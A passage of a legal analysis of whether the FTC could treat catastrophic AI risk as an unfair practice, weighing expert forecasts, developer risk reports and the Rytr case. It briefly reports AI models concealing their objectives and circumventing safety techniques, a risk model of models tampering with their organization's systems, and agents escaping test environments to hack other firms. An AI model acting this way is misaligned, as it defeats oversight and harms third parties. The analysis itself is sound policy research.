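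*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the machine at issue in *Sancho*. A physicist who had studied its safety spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a disastrous black hole. Nobody could be that confident that the theory and calculations behind that figure contained no mistake.

The correction matters most for very small estimates, where almost any mistake would mean the true probability is higher. It can also reduce a high estimate. If an expert's model gives a 30% chance of disaster, but there is a 50% chance that the model is worthless and the danger negligible, the overall probability is about 15%. The FTC would have to scrutinize its own experts as closely as a company's.

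Independent checks can make a low estimate more believable. If two arguments both support an estimate of one in a billion, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is the same one in a thousand, the overall probability is about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a model's predictions about smaller, more frequent accidents, and asking a team of critics to look for dangers the experts missed.

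Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people sometimes have good reason to round very small probabilities down to zero, because the evidence is too coarse to support an exact figure. A company could use this argument against a speculative allegation, while the FTC could use Ord and colleagues' argument against an overconfident safety report. Both arguments are reasonable, so the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

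### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss can be infinite under certain assumptions, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the climate will respond to greenhouse gases, so they must leave some probability for extreme warming. In Weitzman's model, people value each remaining dollar of consumption more and more as they approach having nothing, and the probability of extreme damage falls too slowly to offset this.

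In the St. Petersburg game, an old gambling problem, the expected value is infinite even though every possible prize is finite. A player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected value, so the total has no limit.

A simplified example shows why the largest losses are so important. Suppose a practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and smaller chances of losses of $10 billion, $100 billion and so on. The expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls and on the largest loss that is possible:

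| Each tenfold larger loss is | Expected loss if the maximum is $10 trillion | Expected loss if the maximum is $10 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times less likely | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| 10 times less likely | $5 million | $8 million |
| Half as likely | $781 million | $98 billion |

If nobody has observed a loss above $1 billion, the accident record cannot show directly which row is correct. Weitzman recognized that capping the worst possible loss would make the expected loss finite, but he thought the answer could then depend heavily on the cap. The bottom row illustrates his concern, and the top row shows that it does not apply to every risk.

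The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only if extreme outcomes remain fairly probable, people are strongly averse to risk, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. He also objected that Weitzman's assumptions about preferences imply that society would pay almost anything to remove a minuscule chance of losing all consumption.

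Nordhaus's reply is persuasive against treating expected losses as infinite, but even a finite expected loss can be too uncertain to guide a decision. The reply is also less reassuring about a sudden accident than about climate change, because governments can tighten climate policy as evidence accumulates but may have no time to respond to an accident.

### Posner and Sunstein on catastrophic risk

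Judge Richard Posner did not think this uncertainty was a reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he applied it to the danger from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. He put the cost of human extinction at a deliberately cautious $600 trillion and assumed an annual probability of 1 in 10 million, which gives an expected cost of $60 million a year. The probability had not been measured, but anyone could see how changing it would affect the result.

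Posner also suggested ways to proceed without an exact probability, such as working backward from current spending. If a government spends $10 million a year to remove the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the spending is worthwhile only if the annual probability is at least 1 in 100,000. People can then ask whether a probability that high seems plausible.

Another approach is to look for precautions that cost less than even the lowest estimate of the expected harm they would prevent, like the earlier $1 million precaution that would prevent at least $10 million of expected harm. When the cost falls within the range of estimates, the Commission would need better evidence or a judgment about how much caution is appropriate.

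Cass Sunstein, a law professor, was more willing to depart from expected value. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms. In its modest form, regulators would pay attention to the expected value of even very unlikely catastrophes, including their wider social effects. A stronger form would add a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than their expected losses. If nobody can assign probabilities, regulators might sometimes choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

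Sunstein did not want regulators to guard against the worst case regardless of cost. Precautions can create dangers too, and a rule that forbade every action with a catastrophic worst case could forbid both adopting a new technology and doing without it. He had also warned that vivid disasters can make people neglect probability altogether.

Posner and Sunstein were advising governments on policy, not interpreting Section 5(n). Posner's methods would help the FTC compare a precaution's cost with its benefits, but a remote accident would still not be "likely" under the statute. Sunstein's strongest principle fits the statute least well. It applies when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, but the FTC has to show that injury is likely.

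### What a workable legal rule needs

The most practical response to Pascal's mugging is to set a minimum probability below which a harm doesn't count. Without this floor, a lawyer could make up for almost any weakness in the evidence by describing a larger disaster. A floor produces some odd results, but they are easier to accept than a test that excludes nothing. The floor should be no lower than the smallest probability that evidence can reliably establish, which for an unprecedented accident may be above one in a million. The word "likely" in the FTC's test may require a much higher floor.

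The law also has to specify which risks count together. Just as International Harvester could not rely on the low risk from each tractor, a company that makes 1,000 releases under the same safety policy should not be able to defend each one separately. The Commission should combine all harms of at least a given severity over a stated period, whatever their cause. It should also combine the benefits of those releases over the same period, because comparing the risk of a thousand releases with the benefits of one would unfairly favor a ban.

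The case is harder when 1,000 companies each make one release. No company has created more than a 1 in 100,000 risk, but together they have created a risk of about 1%. In a lawsuit against one company, it would be unfair to count the risks that the other 999 created. The Commission would have a better argument for counting the total in a rule for the whole industry, although Congress has not said whether it may count risk this way.

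Finally, the law needs a standard of proof for the estimate, separate from the floor. As in the Benzene case, the Commission should only have to show that the risk probably reaches the required level, not that a disaster is probable. It should still have to explain how the harm could happen, give a range for the probability, and show that the conclusion does not depend on one questionable model. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out, risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgments, so demanding an exact figure would rule out too much.

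The same standard should apply to a company's evidence. Suppose a company's safety study puts the risk of disaster from a new technology at one in a billion, but there is a 5% chance that the study is flawed and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is about 0.5%, five times a probability floor of 1 in 1,000. To rely on that calculation, the Commission would need evidence for both the 5% and the 10%. It could not simply say that the study might be wrong, since that is true of every safety study.

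## The argument that catastrophic AI risk is an unfair practice

Suppose a company sells access to a powerful AI model and leaves out a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The omission slightly raises the chance of a disaster that would kill millions of people, but no disaster has happened. Someone who wants the Commission to act now could argue as follows:

1. Releasing a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time) without adequate safeguards is a practice in commerce.
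2. The practice raises the probability of a catastrophe.
3. The added risk is significant, given how severe the catastrophe would be.
4. The harm is concrete and would fall on consumers.
5. The release causes the harm, even if somebody else misuses the model.
6. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm.
7. The benefits of the practice do not outweigh the harm.

Premises 1 to 5 are meant to show that the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". Premises 6 and 7 are the other two parts of the test in Section 5(n). The Commission would have to establish all seven.

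### Is the release a practice in commerce? (premise 1)

Selling access to a model is plainly commerce. Giving access away probably is too, since the razor blades in *Philip Morris* were free samples. The Commission has also treated omissions as practices, including Harvester's failure to warn about fuel geysers and Wyndham's missing security measures.

Using the word "adequate" comes close to assuming the conclusion, because people call a safeguard inadequate when they think the remaining risk is too great to justify. The word also gives a company little idea of what to do, and the Eleventh Circuit objected to the order in *LabMD* for the same reason.

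The Commission can avoid both problems by naming the missing safeguard. For example, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The missing safeguard in that case was the filters, and identifying it requires no theory of what makes safeguards adequate.

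Those exchanges were with contractors, however, and some of the dangers that worry developers also arise before a model reaches the public. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic's August risk report considered whether a model might use its access inside an organization to tamper with that organization's systems or decisions. Section 5 covers practices "affecting" commerce as well as practices in it, so a company's internal use of a model might qualify, but a premise about releases does not cover that use.

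### Does the release raise the risk? (premise 2)

The best evidence comes from biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, the estimate was 0.4% if AI companies guarded against jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

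These were answers to conditional questions, and the experts did not find that any model had given half of non-experts this ability. They also thought the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

Premise 2 is also modest, because any increase in the probability makes it true. The Commission needs only some evidence that the safeguard works and that, without it, people would get dangerous help they could not easily get elsewhere.

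That is harder to show when the feared catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This makes the models look more dangerous, but it weakens the case against a company that omits one of those techniques, because leaving out a safeguard that does not work adds no risk.

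### Is the risk significant? (premise 3)

Judging whether a risk is "significant" requires some idea of its probability, and published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to almost certain. Much of the spread comes from people estimating different things.

#### Surveys and forecasts

Among the newest estimates are those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, in May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

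| AI capabilities by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: as good as the best humans, or better, at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the lowest figure, about 1 in 1,250, is 800 times the one-in-a-million chance assumed for the industrial accident in the earlier example. But the forecasts cover every AI system in the world, and they depend heavily on the period. In the slow scenario, the probability is 25 times higher by 2100 than by 2030.

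The LEAP survey also covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if it happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16% to 18% by that year. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

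*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported higher figures for catastrophe. Its survey of 272 experts ran for three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody took further precautions. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, and 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective measures. For AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones, those measures lowered the average from about 17% to 9%.

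These numbers are probably so much higher mainly because Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe broadly. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, for example to democracy. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would count even if it killed no one. They warn that the figures summarize what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely they measured the panel's average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

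Earlier estimates also varied. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, while experts gave it 0.35% and 12%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If the Commission calculated expected harm by giving every respondent's answer equal weight, it would use the mean, which is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

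Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known researchers that range from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that many of these estimates give no date and use different definitions of "doom". Some people who give high figures work for AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

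#### Developers' risk reports

Anthropic's formal assessments of its own models are much less alarming. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered sabotage and other dangers. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

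The method behind the August rating resembles the expected-harm calculation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic defined risk as the expected amount of catastrophic harm, split it by type of misalignment, and treated each part as a product of several factors. But the company rated most of the factors in words. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million could both be rated "low", and a regulator who multiplied them by the same loss would get expected harms that differ by a factor of a thousand.

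Outside reviewers have accepted some of these ratings and rejected others. The evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, METR (2026) called several supporting claims weak and would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the danger that its models would automate research.

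Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% was about AI in general, whereas his company's risk reports rate particular models for particular dangers at one time, so the two do not contradict each other. Assessments of particular models fit premise 3 better, because the practice is one company's release. The most frightening published numbers are about the whole technology, often over decades.

The Commission could also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that advanced AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that sells shares has good reason to disclose even remote dangers, so the warning is an admission that the risk exists but weak evidence of its size.

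#### Evidence or speculation?

In *International Harvester*, Douglas was willing to use indirect evidence of a risk. Expert forecasts are indirect evidence, but a judge would want to know whether the forecasters are reliable.

The forecasting records of superforecasters and experts do not settle which group to believe about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Yet their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 differed by a factor of 35. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the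 skeptics at 0.12%.

Surveying more people would not necessarily help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all subjects came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Answers also depend on who is surveyed. People attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% beforehand, three times the researchers' average on a similar question.

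An estimate is much better evidence when other people can check how the forecaster reached it. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) studied epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. He estimated how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus and avoid being stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. By his estimates, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI coached people in both laboratory work and planning. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

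A company's lawyers could challenge any of these inputs, and the Commission could show how much each one affects the result. A survey median is much harder to challenge, even when the respondents gave written reasons. A court could fairly treat Righetti's model as indirect evidence and the surveys as support for it, but a case that relied on the surveys alone would be close to speculation.

Established public policy could also support the argument. The FTC wrote in its Policy Statement that such policy becomes more important when objective evidence of injury is difficult to obtain. Laws against biological weapons confirm that an attack would be a grave injury, but they do not show how probable an attack is.

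#### Loss of control and large cyberattacks

The evidence is weakest for a loss of human control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, and there is no equivalent of Righetti's count of people who could make a virus. The probability depends on the goals and capabilities of future systems. Anthropic analyzes this in detail in its risk reports, but much of its argument depends on the assumption that the company would have noticed if its models were secretly misbehaving.

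Large cyberattacks are different because people have already carried them out with AI. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI's help. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert in LEAP predicted that reported losses in 2031 would be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Most of the reasons respondents gave for expecting higher losses involved deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages.

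The difference between the two forecasts is $24 billion a year. If a missing safeguard accounted for only 1% of it, the injury would be $240 million a year, spread over many victims, and both halves of footnote 12 might apply. The Commission would need to persuade a court only that the safeguard would have prevented part of an already common loss, not that a remote event was significant.

A case based on fraud losses involving AI is much stronger than one based on human extinction, but it would not show that AI is likely to cause extinction. The Commission would need separate evidence for each harm it alleged.

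### Would the harm fall on consumers? (premise 4)

Deaths in an epidemic and losses from an attack on a bank or a power grid are concrete harms. "Permanent disempowerment" is concrete only if somebody can say what would happen to people, and some of the intangible harms in Saeri and colleagues' definition would be hard to fit under footnote 12.

Most victims of a catastrophe might never have used the model that contributed to it, so they may not count as "consumers". The experts in the same study rated people affected by AI, including members of the public who do not use it, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk.

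The Commission has some good examples to show that injured consumers need not be the company's customers. The small children endangered by the sample razor blades had not bought anything or asked for a sample. The people who lost money in *Neovi* did not have to be Qchex's customers. The phone users whose data Kochava sold were not the buyers.

A company could answer that all these people were still consumers in some ordinary sense, because they had bank accounts or phones, or lived in homes that received free samples. Somebody who catches an engineered virus on a train has no such connection with an AI company. If living in a modern economy makes a person a consumer, then everyone in it is a consumer, and the Commission could use Section 5 against any company that pollutes a river, as Pertschuk once suggested.

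The FTC once declined to go in roughly that direction when it refused a petition for a rule on fuller disclosure of aerosol propellants. At the time, scientists and legislators were studying whether fluorocarbons were safe. The agency said other bodies had more suitable expertise or jurisdiction, and it did not base its refusal on who the potential victims were. This is only slight support for counting bystanders, since the petition was about information for buyers and the agency did not need to decide whether bystanders count.

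A true catastrophe would substantially injure consumers even if the law counted only the model's users. If a model has 100 million users and a disaster kills 10% of humanity, about 10 million of those users would die, assuming they are no safer than anyone else. Excluding bystanders would reduce the harm the Commission could count, but it would not make premise 4 false. It could make the premise false for a smaller disaster, such as an attack on one hospital whose patients had never used the model.

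### Does the release cause the harm? (premise 5)

Under *Neovi*, a company can be liable for predictable misuse by others, and AI developers predict misuse in writing. Anthropic's filing mentions malware, phishing, attacks on infrastructure and dangers in biology. Several companies test whether their models can help with biological attacks, which makes it hard for them to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

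The comparison with Qchex is limited because fraud was common on that site, whereas only a handful of an AI model's users might ever attempt mass murder. According to Lekas, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected to a case against the AI writing tool Rytr partly because the alleged harms depended on what subscribers might have done with its output. The Commission can reply that misuse can be predictable without being common, just as the razor blades were a predictable danger even though most homes would be safe. But that reply works only if enough people would attempt an attack, and Righetti's estimates of that number are among the most uncertain in his model.

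#### A risk that many developers share

The more serious problem is that several companies may offer models with similar abilities. Suppose ten do, and an attacker needs only one of them. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year if none of the models has a filter and zero if all of them do.

| Filters at the other nine companies | Risk if the tenth omits its filter | Risk if the tenth adds it | Risk due to the tenth's omission |
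|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| All nine | 1% | 0 | 1% |

When none of the ten companies has a filter, each can truthfully say that adding one would change nothing, because an attacker would go elsewhere. Yet if all ten had filters, the whole risk would be gone. When the other nine have filters, the tenth is responsible for all of the remaining risk. Dividing the 1% equally gives each company 0.1%, but adding one filter would remove none of the risk in the first case and all of it in the last.

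Real models are not perfect substitutes. An attacker may not know which one lacks a filter, and the most capable model may offer help that the others cannot. If it does, its developer adds some risk by leaving out a filter, whatever competitors do. The Commission would have to show how much better that model was at the dangerous task, and might be able to use companies' own tests as evidence.

Tort law has faced a similar problem in cases where two careless people start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough. Courts have generally held both responsible, because otherwise each could escape liability by pointing to the other's fire. The principle is attractive here, but those cases involved harm that had already occurred. To apply it to an AI release, the Commission would have to attribute to one company its part in a catastrophe that will probably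 never happen.

Developers recognize that they share this risk. Anthropic warned investors about a serious safety incident involving "any frontier AI", even if its own models did not cause the harm, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly every risk. Because the study's definition of responsibility combined ability, duty and causal influence, these ratings support placing obligations on developers as a group but do not show that any one developer caused a particular share of the risk.

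An industry-wide rule would fit the problem better than a lawsuit against one company, for the reason given earlier in the example of a thousand companies that each make one risky release. In writing a rule, the FTC could make the relevant comparison, between no filters and ten filters.

### Could consumers avoid the harm? (premise 6)

Premise 6 is the easiest to defend when the harm is an epidemic or the collapse of a power grid. People cannot protect themselves from an engineered virus by not using the model that helped make it, and few could judge a model's safeguards anyway.

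A company might argue that developers now publish their risks at length and that worried customers can choose a more careful supplier. This is a fair answer to some complaints, such as those about poor advice or lost data. But a warning is useful only if it helps the person in danger avoid the harm. International Harvester's customers could leave the fuel cap closed once they understood the risk, whereas a customer who switches to a safer AI model is still exposed to everyone else's use of the unsafe one.

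Suing afterwards would not help much either, because many of the victims would be dead and the company responsible would be unable to pay the rest. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

Cybercrime is a closer case because people can install updates, keep backups and check with a relative before sending money. A company could reasonably say that its safeguard should not have to prevent the losses that these precautions already prevent. The precautions are less useful against a convincing imitation of a relative's voice, or an attack on a bank whose security the customer cannot inspect.

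The facts that help the Commission on avoidability also make premise 4 harder to establish. People with no connection to an AI company have no chance to avoid its mistakes, but a court would also be most reluctant to call them consumers. The Commission has a stronger argument if it relies on harm to the company's own users, who are plainly consumers and can't escape an epidemic any better than other people can.

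### Do the benefits outweigh the harm? (premise 7)

A frontier model may be enormously valuable, but it keeps most of that value with a filter added. The benefit to weigh is therefore what the company and its users gain from omitting the filter, which includes money saved, an earlier release, and answers to legitimate scientists that an overcautious filter would block.

The value of a safeguard is

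(P₀ − P₁) × number of deaths × value of one life

where P₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the safeguard and P₁ is the probability with it. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. He treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each.

Economists call this the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of any person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $80 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death. Federal agencies have used higher figures, such as the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million for 2024. The epidemic would cost $20 trillion at $8 million per death and about $34 trillion at $13.7 million.

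| Reduction in yearly probability | Value of the safeguard at $8 million a life | At $13.7 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion a year | $343 billion a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion a year | $3.4 billion a year |
| 1 in a million | $20 million a year | $34 million a year |

Suppose the safeguard costs $1 billion a year, including delays and lost uses. Valuing each life at $8 million, its benefit is 200 times its cost in the first row, twice its cost in the second, and 2 percent of its cost in the last. It breaks even at a risk reduction of 1 in 20,000.

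Switching between the two values of a life changes the answer by a factor of 1.7, while changing the probability can change it by a factor of 10,000. The answer also depends on which deaths a court counts. The 2.5 million deaths would be spread around the world, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If a court counted only the American share, every figure in the table would shrink by a factor of about 25, and in the second row the safeguard would no longer be worth its cost.

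The biosecurity forecasts suggest that precautions by AI companies and DNA sellers would together cut the annual risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 1.25% to 0.4%. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth $6.8 billion at $8 million per death. But the forecasts were for a scenario where AI had already taught half of non-experts to make a virus. One company's filter would account for only part of the reduction, and for almost none of it if attackers could use another model.

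Competition also complicates the weighing. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer bears the cost of restricting dangerous capabilities, while everyone shares the benefits. If only the careful company pays for the safeguard, some of its customers may move to a careless one. Consumers would then lose some of the benefits of both the safeguard and competition. This is a reason to apply the same requirement to every developer, and it does not show that the safeguard is worthless.

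Premise 7 therefore holds for a cheap, specific safeguard supported by good evidence, but not for a demand that a company withhold a model altogether because of a probability of harm that might be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

### The argument under each reading

On the sliding-scale reading, premise 3 is easy to satisfy. Even the last row of the table has an expected harm of $20 million a year, four times the $5 million used earlier to illustrate the required level. Premises 1 and 6 also hold, and premise 4 holds at least for the model's own users. Premise 2 holds for misuse in biology and in cyberattacks, but the Commission could not yet prove it for a loss of human control. Premise 5 holds only if the company's model offers an attacker help that competing models do not, and premise 7 holds only if the safeguard costs little compared with the risk it removes. The argument can therefore succeed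 against a company that omits a proven filter from an unusually capable model.

On the threshold reading, premise 3 fails for a catastrophe. The median expert in LEAP put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at no more than 1%, even assuming rapid progress and counting every company's models. Some of Saeri and colleagues' averages would pass a 10% minimum, but they also cover the whole industry and include purely financial disasters. If "likely" means "probable", none of these five-year estimates is high enough. The threshold reading doesn't affect the other six premises, because none of them depends on a minimum probability.

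Even under the threshold reading, the Commission could bring a case over fraud and cyberattacks, which are already causing losses. It could call further injury of that kind "likely" in the ordinary sense, provided it could trace enough of that injury to one company's missing safeguard.

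## What the FTC has done about AI risk, and the limits of its role

The unfairness argument is strongest against a company that omits a proven filter from an unusually capable model. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have made this argument in any public complaint, or to have named a catastrophic AI risk as the injury. The Commission once called an AI tool that wrote product reviews unfair because of what its users might do with it, but later withdrew the case.

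### Rytr and the fake reviews

Rytr sold a writing assistant that drafted emails, blog posts and about forty other kinds of text. One feature drafted product reviews from keywords and a chosen tone, and subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited drafts. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of deception, for giving others the means to deceive, and of unfairness, for offering a service that the agency described as "likely to pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews". Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews. The commissioners approved the final order 3–2 that December.

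The Commission knew that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, more than 240,000 in total, but it had no evidence that anyone had posted any of them.

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented on unfairness, and Andrew Ferguson, who is now the chairman, joined her. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) wrote, "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm". She supported this by quoting the Policy Statement on "merely speculative harms" but, like the Eleventh Circuit judges in *LabMD*, did not mention footnote 12. She also reasoned that if injury had been likely, the Commission could have found at least one false review that reached the public.

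Her reasoning works fairly well for fake reviews. If subscribers had posted only one in 1,000 of those 240,000 drafts, there would have been 240 reviews to find, although a well-written fake is hard to recognize. The majority could have argued, much as in *International Harvester*, that so many separate chances of harm made some harm nearly certain. But that argument would have required an estimate of how many drafts people posted, and the majority offered none.

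The same reasoning fails for a single catastrophic risk, because there will probably be no example of the harm yet. Requiring one would exclude every harm that has never happened, however strong the other evidence for it.

Holyoak also objected that the majority had ignored the benefits. A draft saves time, and it may remind a dog owner to mention that a shampoo affected shedding. She thought banning useful products because people might misuse them was inconsistent with the unfairness test.

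On the deception charge, Ferguson (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the seller of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is responsible for a customer's deception only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. Otherwise, he reasoned, the Commission could sue the makers of pencils and printers. He also mentioned warnings that AI might threaten the survival of civilization. He thought that neither the pessimists nor the enthusiasts understood the technology, and that this was a reason for the Commission "to stay our hand". Congress, he wrote, "has not given us the power to regulate AI".

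Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Commission set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners listed on the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, concluded that the original complaint had not shown a likelihood of substantial injury. They also found that their predecessors had dismissed the tool's benefits without "any empirical or even qualitative evidence". The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) accused the agency of putting technology companies' profits over people.

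The reversal is weak as a precedent. Rytr consented to it, so nobody argued the other side, and no court reviewed it. Ferguson and Meador found that the complaint had not alleged enough facts. They did not hold that a risk can never be an injury, and like Holyoak they did not discuss footnote 12. A later Commission could disagree with them as easily as they disagreed with the 2024 majority. But while they are in office, a complaint that relied only on the possibility of misuse would contradict their order.

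### Agents that escaped from tests

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or using websites. In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents left their closed test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Ferguson discussed responsibility for AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he said the country did not yet need new laws and criticized companies for trying to escape liability by describing agents as if they were people. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*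 (2026) also reported his view that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong.

These were remarks at a public event, not a policy the Commission had voted on. In the passages Zweifel-Keegan quotes, Ferguson explained who is responsible but did not say whether the charge would be unfairness or deception.

Ferguson's remarks are consistent with his opinion in *Rytr*. Rytr made a tool that other people might have misused, whereas a company that runs its own agent both makes and uses the tool, so it can't blame a customer. This makes causation easier to prove when a developer loses control of its own agent, but the remarks give the Commission little help when a stranger uses a released model to make a virus.

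*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating the two developers and METR, which evaluates their models. Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for evidence. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subject was potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

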